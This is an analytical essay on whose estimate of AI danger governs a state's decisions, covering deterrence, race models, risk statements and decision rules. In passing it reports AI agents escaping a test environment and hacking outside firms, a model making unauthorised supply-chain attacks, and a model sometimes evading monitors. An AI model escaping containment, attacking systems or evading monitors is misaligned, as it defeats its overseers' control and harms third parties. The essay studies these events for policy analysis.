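# Whose estimate of AI danger governs what a state does

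## What an AI danger threshold is and why it matters whose it is

A danger threshold is the level of AI capability past which a given actor, which may be a company, a ministry, an army or a head of government, judges further development too dangerous to continue. The idea matters most in writing about the rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The people inside a state who build AI, test it, collect intelligence on foreign projects, plan for war and hold political office put the danger at different levels. Some writers expect fear of the technology to restrain both countries, but they usually give each country a single threshold. A rival that watches the wrong group will misjudge when the state is going to stop development or attack.

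### Deterrence that depends on a threshold

In shared-fear deterrence, rivals hold back because each fears that AI will escape control, whoever builds it. An AI system that nobody can stop endangers the rival's population as much as the makers' own. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if the United States built a superintelligence and failed to control it, the system could disempower both countries, which for China is no better than an American victory. A government that believes this has reason to halt its own projects early and to make others halt theirs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that earlier arms races carried the risks of falling behind and of war, but no risk that the weapons would take control.

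Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, adds the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of it or uses it to dominate everyone else, so states will disable threatening projects before they finish. They would start with espionage and covert tampering, move up to open cyberattacks on datacentres or power plants, and turn to missiles and wider hostilities as a last resort. A state that expects this has little reason to race. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff, but MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. The threat of sabotage can restrain even a state that doesn't fear losing control of AI, whereas shared-fear deterrence depends entirely on the belief that AI can escape control.

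Both arrangements need each state to have a threshold the other can predict. A threat of sabotage restrains a rival only if the rival can tell roughly what would trigger it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the people who matter on each side must already believe the other side regards AI past some point as extremely dangerous or decisive. They borrow a worry from nuclear history, that there is always someone who has not been told.

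Critics doubt that MAIM can meet this need, because it has no clear red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line: a rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, and the deterring state must be able both to monitor it and to communicate it. Hendrycks had proposed one candidate, an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. MIRI replies that this comes very late, leaving little time to react. AI also speeds up research gradually, so a state can approach the line without taking any single step that justifies an attack. Developers cannot predict well what their next model will do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

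In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the recursion as a usable threshold because most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. But they mainly argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could meet a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. States can reduce the uncertainty through dialogue, and if that fails, a rival can learn from the first acts of escalation that it has crossed a threshold.

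They are probably right about precision. The recursion is a weaker candidate than it was, however, because by October 2026 Rendall and colleagues could write that its early stages were arguably visible in the work of AI coding agents. Everyone knows that the American president decides on nuclear use, so a rival is unsure only about what a president would tolerate. With AI, a rival may also be unsure who decides, a difficulty the cyber example leaves out.

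### Estimate, tolerance and threshold

An actor's danger threshold is the level of AI capability at which its danger estimate reaches its risk tolerance. The danger estimate is the probability the actor gives to catastrophe at a given level of capability, and it rises with capability. Risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe the actor would accept for the expected gain.

Simple arithmetic gives the tolerance. Suppose that stopping leaves the actor where it is, that success brings a gain G, and that catastrophe brings a loss L. With a probability p of catastrophe, going on is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. That is positive as long as

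p < G / (G + L).

An actor who thinks catastrophe is 19 times as bad as success is good (L = 19G) has a tolerance of 1/20, or 5%. The formula also gives the ratio of loss to gain implied by a given tolerance. A tolerance of 10% implies a loss nine times the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which implies a loss more than 300,000 times the gain.

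Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept such double-digit risks, and a small change to the formula shows why. If stopping hands victory to a rival, the actor also suffers a loss, S, by stopping, and so goes on while p is below (G + S)/(G + L). With L = 19G and S = G, the tolerance doubles from 5% to 10%, although the actor's view of the catastrophe has not changed. An official who dreads the rival will therefore tolerate more risk than a colleague who does not, even if they read the same test results. The formula also assumes that the actor decides by the average outcome. MIRI notes that a risk-averse leadership may hold back even where the average favours going on, and that fear or ambition may push leaders the other way.

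Suppose capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The director of an AI company thinks the probability of catastrophe rises by one percentage point for every 10 points of capability and tolerates up to 5%, so the director's threshold is 50. A minister thinks the probability rises half as fast, reaching only 2.5% at 50, but tolerates no more than 2.5%. The minister's threshold is therefore also 50.

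If asked only where to stop, the minister and the director would give the same answer. Then a serious accident convinces the minister that the director's estimate was right. The minister's threshold drops to 25, while the director's stays at 50. They now agree about the danger but disagree about where to stop. Predicting how new evidence will move a threshold requires knowing both the estimate and the tolerance behind it.

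### Loss of control and misuse

"Catastrophe" in these calculations can mean different kinds of events. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Misuse is harm done by people with the help of AI, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. As an example of people who might misuse AI, Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A similar group could kill far more if AI guided it through designing and spreading a pathogen. For loss of control, they describe AI repeatedly improving itself faster than its safeguards can keep up, and also companies and armies gradually coming to depend so heavily on AI that switching it off would do too much harm. The two categories can overlap, since a person who deliberately releases an AI agent without safeguards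 commits misuse and may also cause a loss of control.

The remedies for the two dangers differ more than their definitions do. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend guarding against terrorists by keeping chips and model weights (the files that contain a trained model) out of their hands. A state can do that while it continues to build AI, and it may even build faster to improve its defences. Shared-fear deterrence depends on the fear of losing control of an AI, because only an AI that escapes control is as dangerous in a rival's well-guarded laboratory as in one's own.

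Two officials can rank the dangers of misuse and loss of control in opposite orders and still have the same threshold. At a capability of 50, a counterterrorism chief puts the risk of catastrophic misuse at 4% and of loss of control at 1%, while a safety researcher puts misuse at 1% and loss of control at 4%. If both tolerate a total risk of 5%, and risk grows in proportion to capability, both would stop at 50. If the state then secured its models well enough to eliminate the misuse risk, the chief's remaining estimate would reach only 2% at 100, the top of the scale, so the chief would never stop. The researcher would stop at 62.5. A foreign government that had heard both call AI extremely dangerous and expected restraint from both would be wrong about the chief.

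### A formal model with one mind per state

Formal models of AI races depend heavily on treating the state as one person. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) aim to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes all. If superintelligence is uncontrolled, each state loses C. This catastrophe happens 15% of the time if the winner raced and never if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and does so more when technological uncertainty, σ, is low.

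Each state then has two thresholds, which the model expresses as values of C instead of levels of capability. Write s for the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, B = (1 − s)/σ for the boost from racing, and q for the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same policy. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too once

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, the state should pause anyway once

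C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

For two evenly matched states (q = 0.5), the formulas give these values:

| Conditions | C at which to pause if the rival pauses | C at which to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

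Both states race when the danger is below the lower threshold and pause when it is above the higher one. Between the two thresholds, each state would pause if it could trust the other to pause too. When the states are unequal, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard keeps racing because it has more to gain from a sprint.

The logic is sound for a state that has one value of C. But a government's defence minister might put C at 1, its finance minister at 4 and the head of its national AI testing institute at 10. With the other values from the first row of the table, the model implies racing at the first value of C, pausing if the rival does at the second, and pausing regardless at the third. It does not determine which of these is the state's policy. The 15% raises the same problem. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, so the model in effect assigns a profession's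 danger estimate to two governments. Their evidence that the perceived cost is rising combines open letters from scientists, opinion polls and acts of government, which reflect the fears of different people.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that they treat nations as rational actors, although policy comes out of many contests inside each nation, and that they treat C as an objective fact rather than something each player believes. Delaney also acknowledges treating the United States and China as unified actors, and thinks this fits China somewhat and the United States less well, because private American companies make many of the key decisions. Delaney expects Washington to take more control if China began attacking AI projects. That may be right, but the added control would come after the point at which deterrence was supposed to work.

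### Allison's three models

Political science has an older account of this omission. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 in three ways. The usual way, which he called Model I, treats the nation as a rational actor with one set of goals, one list of options and "a single estimate of the consequences" of each. He gave the theory of nuclear deterrence as a leading example. The formal model of the AI race is the same kind of model.

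Model II, organisational process, explains government action as the output of large organisations that follow routines. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether a small air strike could remove the Soviet missiles. The Air Force answered that it might take 500 sorties, because its planners had classed the missiles as mobile. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles took six days, and the small strike became a realistic option. The president's view of his choices had depended on how the planners classified the missiles, and a leader's estimate of AI danger may similarly depend on which tests an agency happens to run and what it counts as a failure.

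In Model III, bureaucratic politics, officials with unequal power and different aims bargain, and the result is often one that none of them intended. For AI, this means that the thresholds people hold can differ from the effective threshold, the level at which a state actually stops its own development or acts against a rival's, whatever its members say. If an intelligence chief would stop at 30, a minister at 50 and a company at 80, the effective threshold depends on the decision rule, which is the formal or informal arrangement that turns their thresholds into one decision. A rival can see little of that arrangement from outside.

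*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes the reassuring argument that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. That follows if the same people make both decisions. But if a regulator can halt a training run and only the military can attack a datacentre abroad, a state may do one without the other.

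Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found Model I too simple, Model III in some ways too complex, and the assumptions behind Models II and III so unclear that the two overlap. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the 1999 revision of Allison's book left some of the conceptual problems unsolved. The models are more useful as a list of places to look than as a theory that predicts what a government will do.

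Bendor and Hammond also propose sorting models of policymaking by the number of decision-makers, whether their goals agree, how rational they are and how much they know, which suits thresholds well. Officials who share every goal can still disagree because they have different information. With AI, this leads them to different estimates of the danger, and better evidence may close that gap. A gap between risk tolerances usually reflects different goals, or a different view of what losing to the rival would mean. The company director and the minister differed in both their estimates and their risk tolerances, and the accident closed only the gap between their estimates.

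## Recording what each domestic actor believes

People in AI companies and governments publish warnings, test scores, strategies and slogans, but hardly any of them publish both a danger estimate and a risk tolerance. An analyst therefore starts by recording each actor's exact words, the date, and the capacity in which the person spoke. For each entry, the analyst also notes what the actor could observe and what the actor stood to gain or lose by warning of danger.

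### Company heads and their staff

The head of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, learns of new capabilities and internal failures before officials do, and has incentives both to speak and to stay quiet. A warning advertises a powerful product and may bring rules that smaller competitors can't afford. It may also unsettle investors, and a company that acts on its own warning falls behind the others. Each company does better by pressing on, although all might prefer that everyone slowed, a problem Axios identifies in the headline of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

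Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He didn't specify an event or a date. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has been vaguer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that Altman then said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society had time to harden itself. He evidently thinks a threshold may lie ahead, but his remark didn't give a probability or a level of capability.

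Safety teams and other staff see training runs and test results directly, and they can lose their jobs for speaking against their employer. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, collected several of their statements from one week in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within a decade. Only Hubinger's statement is an estimate, because Coxon's "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

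The largest collective statement is the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 signers the next day, and Willison (2026) soon reported 1,324. In their only request, quoted by SmarterX, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no level at which anyone should. Senior signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

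OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. According to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI expects that AI may one day accelerate AI development so much that the world will need to pace it. This identifies the capability that worries OpenAI but again gives no level. An analyst can't derive individual danger estimates from the letter's 1,324 signatures.

### Four statements by Paul Christiano

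Paul Christiano has worked on almost every side of the problem. He led alignment at OpenAI, then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and now runs the Alignment Research Center. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee. Within about three months he made four statements about risk:

- In August 2026 Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, quoted him as giving a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.
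- On 9 November, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, he said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, also recorded the definition. After a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would call the shots, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.
- On 16 November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". If developers went full speed ahead without precautions, he added, it would be significantly more. The transcript is in Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
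- EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported a figure near 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps.

The August figure is about methods failing, which need not end in a takeover. The other three are about takeover but differ in time span and in what they assume. The last two are consistent because their assumptions differ. A constant risk of 10% a year adds up to only 27% over three years, but the 50% assumes that companies do nothing. On that assumption, Christiano had already put the one-year risk well above 10%, and a steady 21% a year would produce the 50%.

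Danger estimates should be tied to a level of capability, but these figures are tied to dates. Christiano gave a figure in the same interview that helps convert them, "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, then a takeover risk of more than 10% without a slowdown implies a risk of more than 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 30%, given superintelligence. That is about three times the headline figure, and it is the number to compare with other people's estimates for superintelligence.

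Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano spoke as a private citizen and wasn't reporting the board's views. The figure should therefore be recorded as his, not OpenAI's.

Surveys help check whether such people are unusual. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of about 14% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Which average is used matters for the model by Roussel and colleagues, whose 15% risk from racing is close to the mean. With 5% instead, and the other values from the first row of their results above, two matched states would need a cost of catastrophe of 2.9 rather than 1.6 before pausing alongside a pausing rival. They would pause against a racing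 rival at 5.2 rather than 8.9, because in that model a smaller risk also means a smaller boost from racing. The field changes quickly, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers believed in 2023 than of what they believe now.

### Who can declare a threshold crossed

Companies describe danger more precisely in their safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to such harm. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical would be a model that, for several months, produces new generations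 of AI in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

OpenAI staff run automated tests on a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group may decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper study. The group also receives a report on the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether they are good enough. Leadership then accepts or rejects that advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Any employee may raise a concern or ask for a summary of the findings.

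OpenAI's advisory group can declare that a threshold has been crossed, but it can't halt development alone. If its members raised their estimate of the danger, OpenAI would stop only if its leadership or board agreed.

OpenAI's rivals divide the authority differently. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework left approval to internal governance bodies. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. That is closer to OpenAI's "High" threshold than to its "Critical" one, so a foreign ministry that ranked the companies by their use of the word "critical" would get the order wrong.

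The OpenAI thresholds are also much firmer for some dangers than for others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a lower bar for serious harm: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It sorts models into tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. OpenAI has thus measured loss of control least, although it is the fear that matters most for shared-fear deterrence.

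### The Critical rating for Astra

In 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity, and by 1 September it was convinced that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

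The evidence came from benchmarks and experts. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws had been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

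Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Its actual response was narrower than the long stop that someone who took this for its danger threshold would have expected. It had already paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which involved a different model. It held back certain larger runs for longer, restarted a big one on 28 August, and judged that its new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the rating.

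The Critical level is therefore best recorded as the point at which OpenAI demands more protection. OpenAI's danger threshold is the point at which protection can no longer reduce the remaining risk to a level its leadership will accept, and it has published no number for that. The closest figures measure individual safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. There are other defences besides refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the probability of a successful attack.

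How much risk OpenAI tolerates also depends partly on what its rivals do. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company. These rules are harder to record because OpenAI was rewriting the framework two weeks before the rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

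### What government testers add

Government testers can check a company's claims about capability with less of a commercial stake in the answer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best placed to do this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute. Gold put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at under $15 million. Companies give it early access to models by voluntary agreement. A tester that relies on such agreements may lose access if its findings embarrass a company, or standing if they embarrass ministers, although a serious finding is also its best argument for a bigger budget.

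On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building and securing. AISI's earlier networks had contained a weak path for the models to find, but AISI deliberately left it out of Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating.

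The test was limited because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it isn't evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that Astra solved 39% of the challenges classed as hard, up from 17% for its predecessor, and none of those classed as elite. That's compatible with a Critical rating, which requires success against many hardened systems, not all of them.

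OpenAI and AISI reached different answers on loss of control. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date because Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems in a test built to tempt models into doing so, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often in AISI's own simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests, but an official who reads only one will estimate the danger differently from a colleague who reads the other.

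OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's second loss-of-control tier describes a model that can evade detection "reliably". The advisory group exists to make judgements such as whether succeeding sometimes is close to succeeding reliably.

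### Intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and political leaders

Intelligence agencies watch foreign projects, and failing to warn of a rival's advance damages them far more than warning too early, so their documents tend to present the rival as the danger. According to The Cipher Brief, the annual threat assessment that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released on 18 March 2026 treats AI as a central driver of power and strategic risk. It calls China "the most capable competitor in this field" and predicts that it will try to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. Such a statement affects the tolerance side of the calculation by raising the loss that an American leader would expect from stopping, but it does not address how likely AI is to escape control.

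Military planners see how AI performs in exercises and operations, and moving fast brings them funding. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy. According to The Cipher Brief's summary, the strategy states that speed wins and that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh the risks of moving imperfectly. This is closer to a statement of risk tolerance than anything the companies have published. But it doesn't give the size of either risk, so the Pentagon may believe the danger is low, or believe it is high and have decided to accept it.

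Political leaders rely mostly on information from others, and expressing alarm can lose them votes, unsettle markets and weaken their diplomatic leverage, so their statements are short. When asked in September 2026 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, President Trump answered "No, I don't have any". His private estimate may differ from this public position.

### Whether self-interest explains the warnings

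Many people discount company warnings because companies profit from being thought powerful. The usual reply is that people with less to gain give similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable", which is close to the estimate of Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. Coxon gave up a job to say something similar. Most researchers in the 2023 survey had no company to promote.

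The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than the same number of independent estimates would be. These people read the same papers and test results, and several have worked together. Christiano is both an outsider and a member of an OpenAI board. If they all rely on the same mistaken argument, their estimates will all be wrong. They also don't quite agree, since Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction within ten years and Christiano about takeover within one.

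Where it applies, AISI's test is a better answer to the suspicion that OpenAI exaggerated Astra's hacking ability as advertising, because the result comes from a government laboratory. A company's actions against its own interest are also useful evidence. Goryachev, a commentator, regards OpenAI's pause as the strongest evidence so far that self-governance can produce a decision the company did not want. He overstates it a little, because OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and not to the cyber rating. Still, OpenAI delayed parts of a valuable product for weeks, which a firm that was only advertising would have had no reason to do.

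Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a different and harder objection. They dismiss existential risk as speculative, and they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using it and talk of an arms race to take control of how risk tolerances are set. They fear that the public will end up accepting unreliable systems in weapons and infrastructure. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society should decide how much to accept.

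Their doubts about what AI can do look dated after Zero Energy, although a very capable system can still be too unreliable for a weapon. The complaint about who decides is valid even if the companies' estimates are right, and more agreement on the danger, among staff or anyone else, would not answer it. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over the decade, comes to at least 1% a year for every person alive, or at least 100 times that limit. No legislature has decided to accept 100 times as much risk from AI, and Hubinger's employer continues to build it.

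### Putting unlike statements into one table

The entries can now go side by side. A dash marks a cell that the statement gives no basis for filling.

| Actor and date | Estimate | Tolerance | Kind of danger | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Sept 2025 | 25%, undated | – | Unspecified | A round figure |
| Altman, July 2026 | – | – | Society unprepared | "May" |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | – | – | Automated AI development | – |
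| Hubinger, Sept 2026 | Over 10% in ten years | – | Extinction | Lower bound only |
| OpenAI, Sept 2026 | Critical level in cyber | Risk "sufficiently" reduced, no number | Misuse; unauthorised acts by the model | "Cannot rule out" in August, "believe" in September |
| Christiano, Nov 2026 | About 10% in one year | Below his estimate, for work on algorithms | Loss of control | Nearer 10% than 1% |
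| AISI, Dec 2026 | 23 break-ins in 23 completed runs | – | Cyberattack | High for an undefended network |
| US intelligence, March 2026 | – | – | China taking the lead | Stated as fact |
| Pentagon, Jan 2026 | – | Accepts more risk for speed | Falling behind | Stated as fact |
| Trump, Sept 2026 | No concern about extinction | – | Losing the race | Flat denial |

The analyst should leave the dashes in the table rather than convert "Critical" into 20%, say, or "high risk" into 50%, because an invented number will look as solid as Hubinger's to the next reader. Where a conversion is possible, as with Christiano's figure for superintelligence, the analyst should state the assumption behind it in the same cell.

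The tolerance column has the fewest entries, but behaviour can narrow the range of an actor's possible tolerance. Someone who calls for a halt thinks the risk is higher than they would tolerate. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now", partly because thieves could steal the results, so his tolerance for that work is below the risk he sees in it. A decision to continue sets a lower bound on tolerance. When OpenAI released Astra, its leadership accepted at least the risk it thought remained. This lower bound applies only to people who control the decision. Hubinger's staying at Anthropic doesn't show that he accepts a 10% risk of extinction, since he may think the risk would be higher without him.

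The Pentagon's row needs the most care because it is about a different question from the rows above it. Hegseth's strategy is about getting AI into military use quickly, whereas Christiano is talking about training systems that nobody could control. A general who would accept an imperfect targeting aid tomorrow might still refuse to let anyone build a superintelligence, and readers can't tell from the strategy at what point the general would refuse.

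## Finding the rule that turns several estimates into one decision

A danger estimate affects what a state does only through someone who can stop AI development or keep it going. So an analyst who knows what every actor believes still needs to know the rule that turns those beliefs into a decision. Changing that rule can greatly change the level of estimated danger at which the state stops development, even if everyone's beliefs stay the same.

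### Four rules for five actors

Suppose five actors in one state have different danger thresholds on the 0-to-100 scale of capability. The leading developer's safety team would stop at 40, the intelligence agency at 55, the head of the company at 60, the military at 75 and the president at 90.

If any of the five can halt development alone, it ends at 40, because the safety team objects first. Under majority vote it ends at 60, the median, where a third actor objects. If all five must agree to a halt, it ends at 90, where the president joins the others. It also ends at 90 if the president decides alone.

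Unanimity and a sole presidential decision both give a stopping point of 90, so an observer couldn't tell from that number alone which rule the state uses. But the two rules respond differently to new evidence.

| Decision rule | Effective threshold | If the president's threshold falls to 50 | If the safety team's falls to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any actor can halt | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Majority vote | 60 | 55 | 60 |
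| The president decides | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| All must agree to halt | 90 | 75 | 90 |

A briefing that alarms the president lowers the effective threshold by 40 points if the president decides alone, but doesn't change it if the safety team has a veto. If the safety team becomes more alarmed, that affects the decision directly only where the team has that veto. Under the other rules, the team has to persuade someone else.

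Most real arrangements mix these rules. When two actors must both agree to a halt, the higher of their thresholds applies, and when either can order one, the lower applies. Suppose the president can halt development alone, and the safety team and the intelligence agency can halt it together. The pair would act at 55, well below the president's threshold, so the effective threshold is 55.

The default outcome when a vote fails matters as much as the number of votes required. If the five actors sit on a board that needs four votes to halt development, development ends at 75. If the board instead needs four votes to continue, development ends at 55, when a second objector leaves only three in favour.

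Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that an expert board vote on whether the project may continue. The proposal is for a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive work. At checkpoints, such as before training a model and before using it inside the project, technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that continuing is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board accepted the safety case.

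Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through one designated colleague. Whoever stopped it might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour. A longer halt would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt alone. The length of the halt would thus determine whose threshold governs. The most cautious engineer could stop work for an hour, but only the board or the president could impose the month-long halt that would matter to a rival.

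Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that an insider could use the power to halt as cover for sabotage. Alternatively, staff could be allowed only to request a pause, and a compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. The reviewers would then control the decision even in the first hour.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such arrangements in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Constitutions create some, such as presidents and legislative chambers, and party politics creates others, such as the partners in a coalition. Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences differ more, and when the members of each collective player agree closely among themselves.

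Tsebelis's term "veto" covers more than the power to halt AI development. Where companies may keep building AI unless a new law stops them, a veto player who blocks the law keeps development going. Counting a state's veto players therefore doesn't show whether the state is cautious. The analyst also has to know what happens if they fail to agree.

Suppose, a little artificially, that a legal limit on capability needs the consent of the intelligence agency, the military and the president, who would prefer limits of 55, 75 and 90. Once a limit exists anywhere between 55 and 90, nobody can change it, because any move takes it further from what one of them wants. If there is no limit, which amounts to a limit of 100, all three would like one, but the president would refuse anything below 80, since 80 is as far from 90 as 100 is. The agency would propose 80 and the president would propose 90,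 so the choice of who drafts the law can move the limit by 10 points.

Giving the head of the company a veto too would change nothing, because the head prefers 60, which lies between the preferences of the existing players. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Giving the safety team a veto, when it prefers 40, would widen the range of existing limits that nobody can change. If there were no limit to begin with, it would not produce a stricter law, because the president would still refuse to go below 80.

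### Developers who can each proceed alone

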